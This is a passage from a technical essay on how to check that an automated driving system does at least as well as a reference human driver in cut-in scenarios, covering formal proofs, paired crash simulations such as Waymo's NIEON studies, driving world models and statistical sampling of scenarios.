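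One approach is to calculate where the vehicle could end up. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for vehicles and other machines that a neural network controls. At each time step, a program computes a box that is certain to contain every state the system could be in. If no box touches an unsafe state, the system is safe. If a box does touch one, the box may be too large, so the program divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

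They tested it on 12 standard problems. Eight of the safety requirements were true, and the program proved six. The other four were false, and it calculated the reachable states for each. The problem closest to a cut-in is an adaptive cruise control that must keep its distance when the car ahead brakes. The model has six quantities (a position, speed and acceleration for each car) and a network with five layers of 20 units. The proof covers five seconds and takes half a second to compute. The program failed on a twelve-variable quadrotor and on a spacecraft with only four variables but two network layers of 256 units. Akinwande and colleagues say that even the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes used in autonomous systems. Networks that interpret camera images can have millions of parameters.

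Including a reference driver would add about three quantities to the six in the cruise-control problem. That looks manageable, but the size of the network is the bigger obstacle.

Daggitt and colleagues prove that any controller satisfying a short condition keeps the vehicle safe, then use a specialised solver to check whether the actual network satisfies it. Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Whenever the current and previous sensor readings are both at most 3.25 from the centre, the network's steering output must be within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. If the network meets this condition, the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. They proved this in four theorem provers, and used the same approach for a medical device whose state changes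 continuously.

The main advantage of splitting the proof is that its guarantees can have no time limit. Methods that follow the system step by step lose accuracy over time, because each step's error feeds into the next. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes this problem and points to VerSAILLE, which achieved guarantees with no time limit for aircraft collision avoidance. But a step-by-step proof covers enough time for a cut-in with a ten-second limit.

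To compare a network with model 1, we could require it to brake at least as hard as model 1 would. This condition depends only on a gap, a few speeds and the time since the other car left its wandering zone, so a solver might be able to check it for a small planning network that receives these numbers. Checking a network that receives camera images would be harder, because somebody would first have to define every image that a car 22 metres ahead could produce. The crosswind proof avoids this problem by assuming a limit on the sensor's error.

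### Other road users

The speed proof needs no model of how people drive if the other car moves identically in both runs. If other drivers react to the ego vehicle, a proof needs a rule for their reactions, and nobody has a complete one.

Game logic is one way to avoid relying on a prediction. It describes a game in which one player controls the vehicle and the other controls everything uncertain, and a proof shows that the first player can win whatever the second does. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to write such proofs. GPT-5 proposes proof steps, KeYmaera X checks them, and if the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. This method proved all five test problems, each within eight runs and a budget of $24. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none, and GPT-5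 without the summaries proved two. One problem, about cooling a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. Because KeYmaera X checks every step, a mistake by GPT-5 leads to a failed attempt and not to a false theorem.

The largest of these problems, which include a train with several air-brake modes, have a handful of variables and formulas. None involves road traffic or compares two systems. Writing proofs by hand has taken a lot of effort in this kind of verification, so the results make larger driving models more practical, and newer language models should be able to do more.

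In a game that compares two drivers, the earlier matching condition has to apply to the opponent too. Otherwise the opponent could block the ADS but let the reference driver pass, and almost every ADS would lose.

### Switching inside the reference driver

Model 1's thresholds make it jump from one mode of behaviour to another. For example, it can brake for a drift of 0.38 metres but not for one of 0.37. An invariant that relies on smooth change does not carry across such jumps, so a proof has to treat each mode separately.

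If each driver goes through four modes (waiting, increasing the braking, full braking and matched speed), the two drivers together have 16 combinations of modes, and a single run can pass through up to seven of them. The order of the two drivers' mode changes can also vary between runs. In their third case study, Kolčák and colleagues handle one switch in one of the two cars by aligning the runs piece by piece. Kabra and colleagues solved a train problem with more switching, but it involves only one system.

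An engineer can often remove a switch by proving a stronger requirement. For example, a simplified driver could brake 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves its wandering zone, however far away it is. In a cut-in where the other car holds its speed, this driver never has a smaller gap than model 1. An ADS that is never faster than the simplified driver is therefore never faster than model 1, and the proof no longer needs the two-second threshold. But some good systems will fail the stronger requirement. An ADS that slows gently and late for a car 60 metres ahead may do as well as model 1 and still be faster than the simplified driver for a while.

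### All scenarios at once

The requirement applies to every combination of gap, speeds and sideways speed. A proof that uses symbols instead of numbers can cover them all, as the speed proof does for the starting gap. For an ADS that has a 0.5-second delay and reaches 9 m/s² in 0.2 seconds, comparing D with model 1's value gives one inequality in the closing speed v, which anyone can check for all relevant v.

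Tools that check a network step by step work on ranges of numbers. In the cruise-control problem, the gap ranges from 79 to 100 metres, but each car's speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. Covering speeds from 20 to 60 km/h would take 56 such ranges per car, or about 3,100 pairs. At half a second per pair, that would take 26 minutes if the other pairs are no harder to check. This is feasible for a tiny network, but each additional quantity, such as sideways speed, multiplies the number of cases.

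Finding the boundary between safe and unsafe values is harder than checking whether given values are safe. According to *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999), no algorithm can find the safe values for every system of clocks, even when each system has only one unknown parameter. Annex 3's critical gaps are boundaries of this kind, but model 1 is simple enough that a formula can give its critical gaps.

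As with finite models, mixing "for every" with "there is" makes the problem harder. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) gives a method for planning continuous movements under these mixed requirements by repeatedly searching for counterexamples. If there are infinitely many possible control inputs, the method needs a cap on the number of attempts and may stop without an answer. The matched comparison with a deterministic reference driver avoids this mixture.

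### Does the model fit the road?

A proof is about equations, so the car can still crash even if the proof is correct. Suppose an engineer has proved that the ADS with the 0.5-second delay never does worse than model 1. On a rainy night, its cameras detect a merging car a second late, so it behaves like the ADS with the 1.5-second delay. It hits the other car from a gap of 21.2 metres, where model 1 would have avoided hitting it. The crash happens because the proof's assumption about the delay was wrong, even though the proof itself is valid.

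Rain also affects the tyres. If the wet road limits the ADS to 5 m/s² while the simulated model 1 still brakes at 7.59 m/s² on a dry road, the ADS does worse at closing speeds above about 25 m/s, even if the cameras work perfectly. If both are on the same wet road, the ADS does better at every speed. The engineer has to choose between these comparisons before writing the proof.

Simplifying the equations causes smaller errors. Akinwande and colleagues calculate movement in steps, assuming that speed is constant within each one. The steps are 0.1 seconds long in the cruise-control problem. For a braking car, this overestimates the distance covered. In the cut-in with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the error adds up to about half a metre, so model 1 would appear to need 21.5 metres. In a proof using those steps, a cut-in at 21.2 metres would wrongly count as unpreventable, and an ADS that crashed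 in it would be excused.

Proofs about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for a single vehicle, depend in the same way on assumed reaction times and braking limits. Better provers don't reduce this dependence, but a formal proof requires the engineer to write down every assumption. Track tests and road recordings can then show how often the ADS takes longer than 0.5 seconds to start braking, or brakes more weakly than the proof assumes.

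## How are the two drivers run through the same scenario?

A simulation can test the car's actual software, so engineers do not have to summarise it as a delay and a braking curve, as they do for a proof. In a coupled simulation, the ADS and the reference driver go through the same scenario with the same outside inputs and random draws, so any difference in the outcome comes from the drivers.

### From a crash to two simulated drives

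Engineers can make up a scenario by choosing a gap and some speeds, or take one from a recording. A real crash is harder to use because a human driver is already in it. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, worked out how to put the ADS in that driver's place, and in 2022 Scanlon and colleagues added the NIEON reference driver. For a cut-in, the procedure is roughly this:

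1. Reconstruct the positions and speeds of both cars before the crash.
2. Delete the original driver's braking or swerving, and continue the earlier course as if the other car were not there.
3. Find where and when this course would have met the other car's.
4. Place the ADS on the road at the speed it would normally drive, timed so that it would reach the same point at the same moment if it ignored the other car.
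5. Start the ADS while the other car is still out of sensor range, so that the software has settled before the conflict, and let it drive.
6. Run the reference driver through the same conflict. For both runs, record whether there was a collision, the impact speed and the risk of serious injury.

Without step 2, whoever takes over would benefit from the original driver's braking. Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the original driver started braking at 4 m/s² after 0.5 seconds. If the model 1 driver takes over at 1.15 seconds, when its own braking begins, the ego vehicle has already slowed by 2.6 m/s. Model 1 then needs a gap of only 16.4 metres and avoids the crash. Without the original driver's braking, it needs 21.0 metres and hits the other car.

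NIEON has the same speed and course as the ADS until its response time has passed, so somebody has to decide when that time starts. Waymo's researchers follow written guidelines to mark by hand when the surprising movement begins and when it has become unmistakable. In the cut-in, starting the response time 0.2 seconds earlier would reduce the gap the reference driver needs by two metres.

Any random values in the scenario must also be the same for both drivers. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tests Baidu's Apollo driving software as the rear driver in scenarios based on Chinese crashes. The simulator picks a new random deceleration for the car ahead at every time step. To compare Apollo with a reference driver, an engineer would have to save these values from one run and reuse them in the other. Otherwise the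 car ahead might brake harder for one driver than for the other.

Starting both runs from the same random seed does not always give each road user the same random numbers in both. If all road users draw from one stream, a pedestrian who hesitates in only one run uses an extra number, and the later numbers go to different road users than in the other run. Giving each road user a separate stream prevents this. Using the same random numbers in both runs also makes estimates from samples more precise.

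### Replaying other road users or letting them react

The simplest way to keep the outside inputs identical is to replay everybody else's recorded movements in both runs. But those people were reacting to the original driver, who is no longer there. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for test drives in which a trained operator could take over from the ADS. In one example, the ADS slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is staying put, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the car behind never has to slow. If engineers then simulate what the ADS would have done and replay the car behind as recorded, the two cars may appear to collide.

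Replay can penalise early braking in the cut-in too. Suppose the original driver started braking at 6 m/s² after 1.3 seconds, and a van 12 metres behind did the same one second later and ended up two metres away. The replayed van keeps going at 60 km/h until 2.3 seconds have passed, so it collides with an ADS that brakes just as hard after 0.5 seconds. A real van driver with the same one-second delay would have braked earlier and kept the same two metres. Model 1 stays clear of the replayed van because it brakes later, after 1.15 seconds, so the ADS fails the comparison.

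The replayed movements of the merging car can also bias the result. Take the ADS from the earlier crash log, which starts braking at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds. Suppose the merging driver really speeds up at 2 m/s² if the ego vehicle has not slowed by then, and otherwise holds a steady speed. Each way of simulating the merging car gives a different range of counterexamples:

| Merging car in the simulation | Gap the ADS needs | Gap model 1 needs | Counterexamples |
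|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed from a drive in which it held its speed | 23.3 m | 21.0 m | 21.0 to 23.3 m |
| Replayed from a drive in which it sped up | 21.3 m | 19.7 m | 19.7 to 21.3 m |
| Reacts to the ego vehicle | 21.3 m | 21.0 m | 21.0 to 21.3 m |

Both replays are unfair to this ADS. In the steady replay, the ADS doesn't get the help that the merging driver would have given it. In the other replay, model 1 gets help that it would not have received, because it slows in time for the merging driver to hold a steady speed. Which replay an engineer gets depends on how the original driver behaved. If the ADS braked earlier than the reference driver, the steady replay would be unfair to the reference driver instead, and some crashes would wrongly count as unpreventable.

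A reactive model removes these errors only if people behave as it predicts. If the modelled merging driver sped up at 3 m/s², the ADS would need only 20.6 metres and would seem to do better than model 1. An ADS that brakes too late could then pass because the modelled drivers always make room for it. Engineers can run the scenario both with a merging car that reacts and with one that holds its speed, and see whether the result changes. A cut-in at 21.1 metres is a counterexample in every row of the table, but one at 22 metres is a counterexample only if the merging car holds its speed.

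Schwall and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first replay the recorded paths of the other road users, and replace a path with a model of human braking and swerving only if the replay produces a collision. This can remove a false collision, but it can never add one that the replay missed, such as a crash in which the other driver would have panicked and braked. Of the 47 contacts they report from 6.1 million miles of driving, 29 occurred only in simulation, so the choice of method affected much of their safety record.

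### What the two runs must share

The same objects must be able to block both drivers' views of the road. Suppose a lorry hides the merging car for half a second after it leaves its wandering zone. Model 1 still needs 21.0 metres if it reads the car's position directly from the simulator, but 26.0 metres if it has to wait until the car is visible. The ADS perceives the scene through simulated sensors with noise, delay and limited range, so a reference driver who sees through lorries has an unfair advantage. But if the ADS can see over a hedge because its sensors are on the roof, that is a real advantage and belongs in the comparison.

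The two drivers also need the same brakes, tyres and road surface. NIEON can brake at up to 8.3 m/s² and reaches that in less than 0.3 seconds, so the simulator has to lower that braking limit on a wet road.

Speed is harder to keep the same for both drivers, because an ADS that approaches more slowly meets a different conflict. Suppose the ADS approaches at 50 km/h and a reference driver would have chosen 60. If both start 100 metres from the conflict point, the ADS is still 17 metres away when the reference driver reaches it, so the ADS may miss the conflict only because of timing. Step 4 removes this timing difference but keeps the ADS's lower speed.

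When both drivers meet the cut-in at a gap of 14.5 metres, the ADS with the 1.5-second delay hits the merging car at a closing speed of 10 km/h. If model 1 starts at the ADS's speed of 50 km/h, it avoids the crash, so the ADS fails. If model 1 arrives at 60 km/h, it crashes at 34 km/h, so the ADS passes. Using the same speed for both drivers tests only the emergency response, while letting each arrive at its own speed tests the whole drive. An authority needs both results, since an ADS might otherwise make up for poor emergency braking by driving slowly, or for driving fast by braking well.

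### Waymo's comparison on fatal crashes

For the Chandler study, Scanlon and colleagues requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017 and received material on 92. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, data recorders in the cars. The firm did not know that Waymo had ordered the work.

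Waymo then left out vehicles unlike its own, such as motorcycles and lorries, and places where its service could not drive, such as roads with limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles for the ADS to replace. In 52 of the 91 cases, the ADS replaced the road user whose unexpected move had started the conflict. It avoided all 52 crashes without urgent manoeuvres, for example by not running a red light. NIEON only responds to conflicts, so it was not used in those cases.

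In the other 39 cases the ADS replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of these were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the ADS from behind. Ordinary driving prevented 20 of the rest, which left the 16 conflicts for the comparison with NIEON. By type of crash, the results were:

| | ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes avoided | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Junction crashes avoided | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
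| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

For the last row, Scanlon and colleagues took the highest probability of serious injury to anyone in each simulated crash, added these up, and compared the total with that for the original crashes. The probabilities come from statistical models and describe typical people. In the 2021 study, four of the original crashes had modelled risks of only 11 to 48 per cent, although each had killed someone.

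All six of NIEON's crashes involved a vehicle turning left across the ego vehicle's path. In three of them, NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before impact. The ADS did better mainly because it responded earlier.

The other vehicle in these simulations never reacts, even if its real driver did. Scanlon and colleagues call this conservative, since drivers often brake or swerve before a crash and so help each other. The assumption is conservative for the number of crashes the ADS avoids, but not necessarily for its lead over NIEON. In the cut-in table, a merging car that never reacts leaves the later-braking driver two metres worse off and makes no difference to the earlier-braking one. NIEON braked later than the ADS at these junctions, so a turning driver who reacted might have narrowed the ADS's lead.

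The paper lists several other limits. The simulations covered only one version of each crash, although police records leave speeds and positions uncertain. Some crashes that the ADS avoided were close calls, and it might have avoided others under slightly different conditions. The reconstructions mostly omit surrounding traffic, which could block a driver's view or an escape route. NIEON had one response time per case, and the simulations did not include failures of the ADS's components. Since all the original drivers were human, the data contain no conflicts that only an automated vehicle would cause. The two drivers' results differ by two crashes, so any of these limits could affect the comparison.

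SAE International, an engineering association, listed the study for publication in April 2026 with unchanged figures. The ADS runs behind those figures come from the 2021 study, which used software from February 2021, so they are weak evidence about the software Waymo uses now.

Waymo has also applied a model of a human driver to its own crashes, including the one in which its car hit the child in Santa Monica. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed. Peer review can check the method, but the estimate for one crash also depends on inputs such as the approach speed and when the child became visible. The car's sensors recorded that crash, so an investigator can check those inputs far better than in a crash known only from police reports.

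### Can the simulator be trusted?

Kusano and colleagues compare Waymo's simulator with reality by running about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The ADS keeps driving even if it is about to crash, so the targets are soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track, and if the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, meaning that it does not slow down sooner. Tests with soft dummies cannot show whether the simulator accurately simulates a car cutting in at 60 km/h. A track test also cannot validate NIEON, because no human drives as NIEON does all the time. NIEON's half of the comparison therefore depends on how well its response times and manoeuvres fit human data.

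A pessimistic simulator is safe for counting the ADS's crashes, but it can be too lenient when the ADS is compared with a reference driver. Suppose the simulator lets both drivers brake at only 5 m/s² on a road where 7.6 is possible. Model 1 then appears to need 23.4 metres instead of 21.0. At a gap of 22 metres, the ADS with the 1.5-second delay crashes both in the simulator and on the road. The ADS's crash is excused because model 1 also crashes in the simulator, but model 1 would have avoided the crash on the road.

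Results can also vary between identical runs, because software modules exchange messages in a slightly different order each time. The 2021 study ran every case five times and kept the worst result, and no case switched between crash and no crash. Kusano and colleagues repeated a much larger test about ten times. In 95 per cent of comparisons, the score for a group of scenarios changed by at most 1.5 per cent for collisions and 0.6 per cent for serious injuries. A 1.5 per cent change is small, but it is larger than the 0.5 per cent lead of an ADS that has one fewer collision than the reference driver in 200 scenarios.

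### Video models that imagine a different drive

A conventional simulator such as the open-source CARLA stores the exact position of every car, so anyone can rerun a scene with a different driver. Driving world models, by contrast, are neural networks trained on driving video to generate the camera images that would follow if the ego vehicle took a given course. Developers often present them as a way to see what would have happened in a recorded drive if the vehicle had acted differently.

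Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that the models usually receive only the new course and the recording up to the moment of choice, so they have no information about a car that pulled out after that moment. The standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps: use everything observed to infer what the world was like, change the action, and predict the result. The usual way of running world models skips the first step.

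To measure the error, Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in CARLA and ran each one three times. The first run is the recorded drive, where a car cuts in, for example. In the second, the same car cuts in but the ego vehicle speeds up, brakes or stops. The third repeats the second without the cut-in. A score of 1 means a generated video matches the second run, and 0 means it matches the third.

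One of the two image-comparison networks gave two published models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scores of 0.38 and 0.31 overall, and 0.45 and 0.39 on cut-ins. In one cut-in, Vista's video left out the merging car, and DrivingWorld's kept it in its original lane. An engineer who used such a video to test whether a reference driver could have avoided a recorded crash would conclude that it could, because no car enters its lane in the video. The ADS would then fail for a crash that may have been unpreventable.

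Zhang and colleagues raised the overall scores to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining either model. They estimated the distance to every visible surface in the recording, moved those pixels to where they would appear from the new camera position, and used each model to fill in the rest.

However, a high score shows only that some car merged, not that the right car merged at the right distance. When the researchers deliberately used pixels from a different recording of the same kind of event, the models still scored 0.62 and 0.64, close to the 0.66 and 0.67 they got from the right recording in that test. A second measure, which compares the images region by region, did detect the substitution. But neither measure gives distances in metres, and the verdict in a cut-in can depend on a difference of less than a metre in the gap.

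The benchmark also replays the other cars from scripts, and Zhang and colleagues say that assessing liability would require cars that react. They limited the window to the first second after the ego vehicle changes course so that other drivers would have little time to respond. This window is shorter than model 1's delay before braking.

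## How much can sampled scenarios show?

A coupled simulation gives an answer for one scenario at a time. To judge an ADS over a whole scenario space, engineers simulate a sample of scenarios and use statistics to draw conclusions about the rest. To do this, they need to know which scenarios occur on real roads and how often.

### Where the probabilities come from

Before scenarios can be sampled, someone has to choose the numbers that describe them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use two for a cut-in: the gap and the speed difference when the other car begins to move sideways. They assume that the other car then holds its speed and does not react. This excludes the original twelve-metre cut-in, where the other car slows down as it merges, so sampling their scenarios cannot reveal a crash in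 that cut-in, however many are sampled.

Engineers then fit a probability distribution to recorded traffic. Drone recordings such as highD, made above German motorways, show how every vehicle on a short stretch of road moved, but a few hours of normal traffic contain almost no crashes. Naturalistic driving studies, which put cameras and sensors in people's own cars, capture some crashes and near-crashes. Crash databases cover many more crashes, but Kusano and colleagues note that they lack detail about how the vehicles moved beforehand and that certain types of collision often go unreported.

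*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of urban traffic recorded by automated test vehicles. A type of cut-in that accounts for one in every 3,900 cut-ins has a 5 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of that size, and a type that accounts for one in every 100,000 has an 89 per cent chance.

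The fitted curve still gives such cut-ins a probability, but that number comes from the curve's formula, not from recordings. Suppose one engineer fits a normal curve and another fits a logistic curve, a slightly different bell shape, with the same average and spread. The curves nearly agree at two standard deviations from the average, putting 2.3 and 2.6 per cent of cut-ins further out on that side. At four standard deviations, they put one in 32,000 and one in 1,400 further out. Both engineers would expect fewer than one cut-in that extreme among 1,000 recorded cut-ins, so they could not tell from the recordings who is right. If the ADS crashes only in cut-ins that extreme, their estimates of its crash rate differ by a factor of 22.

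Crash records can help correct how often a simulation produces rare, dangerous events. Liu and colleagues simulate city traffic in which human drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and they adjust how often this happens until the simulated mix of crash types matches the records. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it looks, because crash records also guided the adjustment.

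*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the scenario space in which a vehicle is unsafe, without using probabilities. But the volume depends on how the gap between vehicles is measured. If gaps run from 0 to 100 metres, cut-ins at a closing speed of 25 m/s take up the same volume as those at 5 m/s. If the same gaps are measured in seconds to collision, the faster cut-ins take up a fifth as much, so a vehicle that fails at high closing speeds looks safer.

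### When no counterexample turns up

Suppose engineers draw n scenarios independently from the right distribution, run both drivers through each, and find no counterexample. If counterexamples have probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean samples, the bound is 0.1 per cent. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million samples. If 1,000 cars each meet ten cut-ins a day, a bound of 0.1 per cent allows ten crashes a day that the reference driver would have avoided, while a bound of one in a million allows one every 100 days.

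Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a commercial self-driving truck in a cut-in 2,000 times, with random errors in where the truck perceived the other vehicle. The truck never crashed, so the upper bound on its crash probability in that cut-in is 0.15 per cent. The runs took 26 hours, so 3 million runs would take four and a half years on one machine, or a day and a half on a thousand machines. Warner and colleagues give a price of $1.20 an hour for a cloud machine, at which 3 million runs would cost about $47,000. A large company can afford that for one kind of cut-in, but it would have to pay again for every other kind of conflict and, strictly, for every software update.

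The upper bound rises with each counterexample, and is about 4.7/n for one counterexample in n samples. The ten counterexamples in 10,000 samples in the earlier table give an observed rate of 0.1 per cent and an upper bound of 0.17 per cent. An authority that tolerates 0.15 per cent and requires 95 per cent confidence should therefore reject this ADS or ask for more samples, even though the observed rate is below the limit.

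### Why samples alone cannot prove pointwise dominance

A sample with no counterexamples is evidence that they are rare, but pointwise dominance requires that there be none. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the copy of model 1 that reacts a thousandth of a second late has counterexamples only at gaps between 21.00 and 21.01 metres. If gaps are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 metres, 3,000 samples will miss that centimetre 74 per cent of the time. Smaller delays are even harder to detect, and for any finite number of samples, some delay is small enough to go undetected.

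With an extra assumption, tests can also cover the starting gaps between those sampled. Suppose an ADS needs 19 metres to avoid a collision in this cut-in and model 1 needs 21. Suppose also that the distance left over after braking changes by at most 2 metres for each metre of starting gap. A test at 21 metres leaves 2 metres over, which rules out a collision at any gap within a metre of 21. Tests at 24, 30 and 45 metres leave more distance and so cover wider ranges. Together, the four tests prove that the ADS never collides at gaps from 21 to 58 metres at that closing speed. If the ADS needed 20.99 metres, tests near 21 metres would have to be about a centimetre apart.

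Nobody has such a smoothness bound for most driving software. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, got stuck in a small roundabout only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it. The system would have passed a test with the other vehicle slightly to one side.

Liu and colleagues' own cut-in test relies on a weaker version of the assumption. A vehicle that passes one cut-in will "with high probability" pass similar ones, and the neighbourhood of cut-ins that count as similar shrinks as the difficulty rises. Autoware.Universe passed all 36 cut-ins, each run three times, so Liu and colleagues credit it with the skill at 95 per cent confidence. Without the neighbourhoods, 36 independent passes would show only that the failure rate in that mix of tests is at most 8 per cent, at the same confidence. The neighbourhood sizes come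 from fixed values for each level of difficulty, so the 95 per cent figure depends on those values as much as on the tests.

The same test implicitly includes a reference driver. Liu and colleagues rate each cut-in by the braking needed to avoid a crash and exclude those that need harder braking than any human driver in the recordings achieved.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, can also be used to estimate results more extreme than any in the sample. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) uses it to estimate the worst case over all runs of a system. The method fits a standard curve to the highest results, such as the top 5 per cent, and calculates where the curve ends. An engineer could use it to estimate how much faster, at worst, the ADS hits the other car than the reference driver does. The method assumes that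 the unseen extremes continue the pattern of the seen ones. A fault like the one in the roundabout does not follow that pattern, so the curve would not reveal it.

### What pairing gains

Comparing averages is much easier, particularly if both drivers face the same scenarios. In the table of 10,000 cut-ins, the ADS alone crashed in 10, the reference driver alone in 30, and both in 60. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only the cases in which one driver crashed and the other did not. If the two were equally good, each such case would be as likely to go one way as the other. The statistic is

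(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

Two equally good drivers would produce a value this large only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the ADS's lower average is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Had the engineers instead drawn 10,000 cut-ins for the ADS and a different 10,000 for the reference driver, the same totals of 70 and 90 crashes would give a statistic of only 2.5, which luck produces about 11 per cent of the time. They would need roughly 40,000 cut-ins per driver to match the paired result. The variance of the difference explains why:

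Var(a − r) = Var(a) + Var(r) − 2 Cov(a, r).

Because crashes are rare, the variances of the two totals are close to 70 and 90, and their covariance is close to 60, the number of shared crashes. With separate samples the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference between the totals is about 70 + 90 = 160. Testing both drivers on the same scenarios reduces it to about 160 − 2 × 60 = 40, because a sample with unusually many very short gaps raises both totals and much of the effect cancels in the difference.

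The shared random draws of a coupled simulation reduce the variance for the same reason, as long as the two drivers crash together more often than chance. If their crashes were independent, the two drivers in the table would crash together less than once in 10,000 cut-ins, so the 60 shared crashes reduce the variance considerably. Shared draws would increase the variance only if the scenarios that made one driver crash tended to be safer for the other.

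A statistically significant average result does not remove the ten counterexamples, and it may not hold within groups. Among the motorcycle cut-ins, only the ADS crashed in eight scenarios and only the reference driver in two. The test statistic is 3.6, just under the usual threshold of 3.84. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, because an authority could not prove from these results that the ADS is worse for motorcyclists, and a manufacturer could not prove that it is as good.

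### Testing the dangerous scenarios more often

Most randomly drawn cut-ins are easy for both drivers and teach engineers nothing. According to *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), the number of plain samples needed to see a rare event even once grows as one divided by its probability. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, called the proposal, and c(x) equal 1 for a counterexample and 0 otherwise. Then

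P(counterexample) = E_q[c(x) p(x)/q(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose short gaps make up 1 per cent of cut-ins, and the engineers devote half of 2,000 tests to them. Each short-gap test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other test a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 100 of the short-gap tests and none of the others are counterexamples, the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 0.1 per cent. This is the same rate as ten in 10,000. The typical error, however, falls from about a third of the estimate to about a tenth, with a fifth as many tests.

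The formula is correct only if q(x) is above zero wherever counterexamples occur. If the engineers tested only short gaps, the estimate would miss a camera fault that affects cars merging far ahead, and the error bars would still look narrow. Giving those cases a small share of the tests is not much safer. Suppose the fault causes a crash in one of every 5,000 easy cut-ins. The 1,000 easy tests will miss it 82 per cent of the time, leaving the estimate at 0.1 per cent. If one test hits it, the weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to 0.2 per cent. The true rate is 0.12 per cent, so the estimate will be wrong for nearly every set of tests, although it is right on average over many sets.

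This risk is real for automated vehicles, since engineers usually choose the proposal with a model of what is dangerous for a human driver. Liu and colleagues' simulator, for example, uses a model of human driving in place of the ADS to find the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash, then makes that vehicle behave dangerously more often. But they also cite a study in which over 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A proposal based on what is dangerous for human drivers rarely samples such situations.

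Liu and colleagues simulated about 3,500 laps of a test town, which took 936 hours of computing. They estimated that Autoware.Universe, which had passed every cut-in, crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about a thousand times as often as human drivers. The simulation supplied the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out any errors by the cameras and other sensors. Measuring the crash rate of a good ADS takes far more driving. With plain sampling, a million miles without a crash would only show that its rate is no higher than the human one.

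Warner and colleagues trained a generative model to produce the perception errors that bring the truck closest to a crash. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs of a cut-in that had produced none in 2,000 ordinary runs. They class four of the nine as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s². But a careful driver might never have got into that position, so only a run with the reference driver could show whether the crash was preventable. The 3 per cent collision rate is also not a crash rate in traffic, because nobody has weighted the runs by how often such errors occur. Even a weighted rate would apply only to an assumed sensor, because the errors come from a specification and not from measurements. Under that specification, a vehicle 20 metres ahead can typically appear 1.4 metres too near or too far.

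*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides statistical guarantees that hold for a finite number of weighted samples. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event simulation for relying on simplified random models, which can make the interactions between road users unrealistic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes importance sampling for road tests, where engineers seek out conditions in which the system is more likely to misbehave and correct for that choice afterwards.

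### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo chooses its scenarios differently. Kusano and colleagues start from a structured description of who could conflict with whom, on what kind of road and during which manoeuvre, and remove the combinations that cannot occur where the service operates. They compare the result with national crash databases, naturalistic driving studies, dashcam footage and Waymo's own logs, and add any scenarios that are missing. Before the San Francisco launch, for example, they found that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in the city as in suburban Chandler, so they staged scenarios in which pedestrians break out of a crowd.

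The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with a vehicle. The ADS passed the group rule against NIEON in all 35 groups, for vehicles as a whole, and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole.

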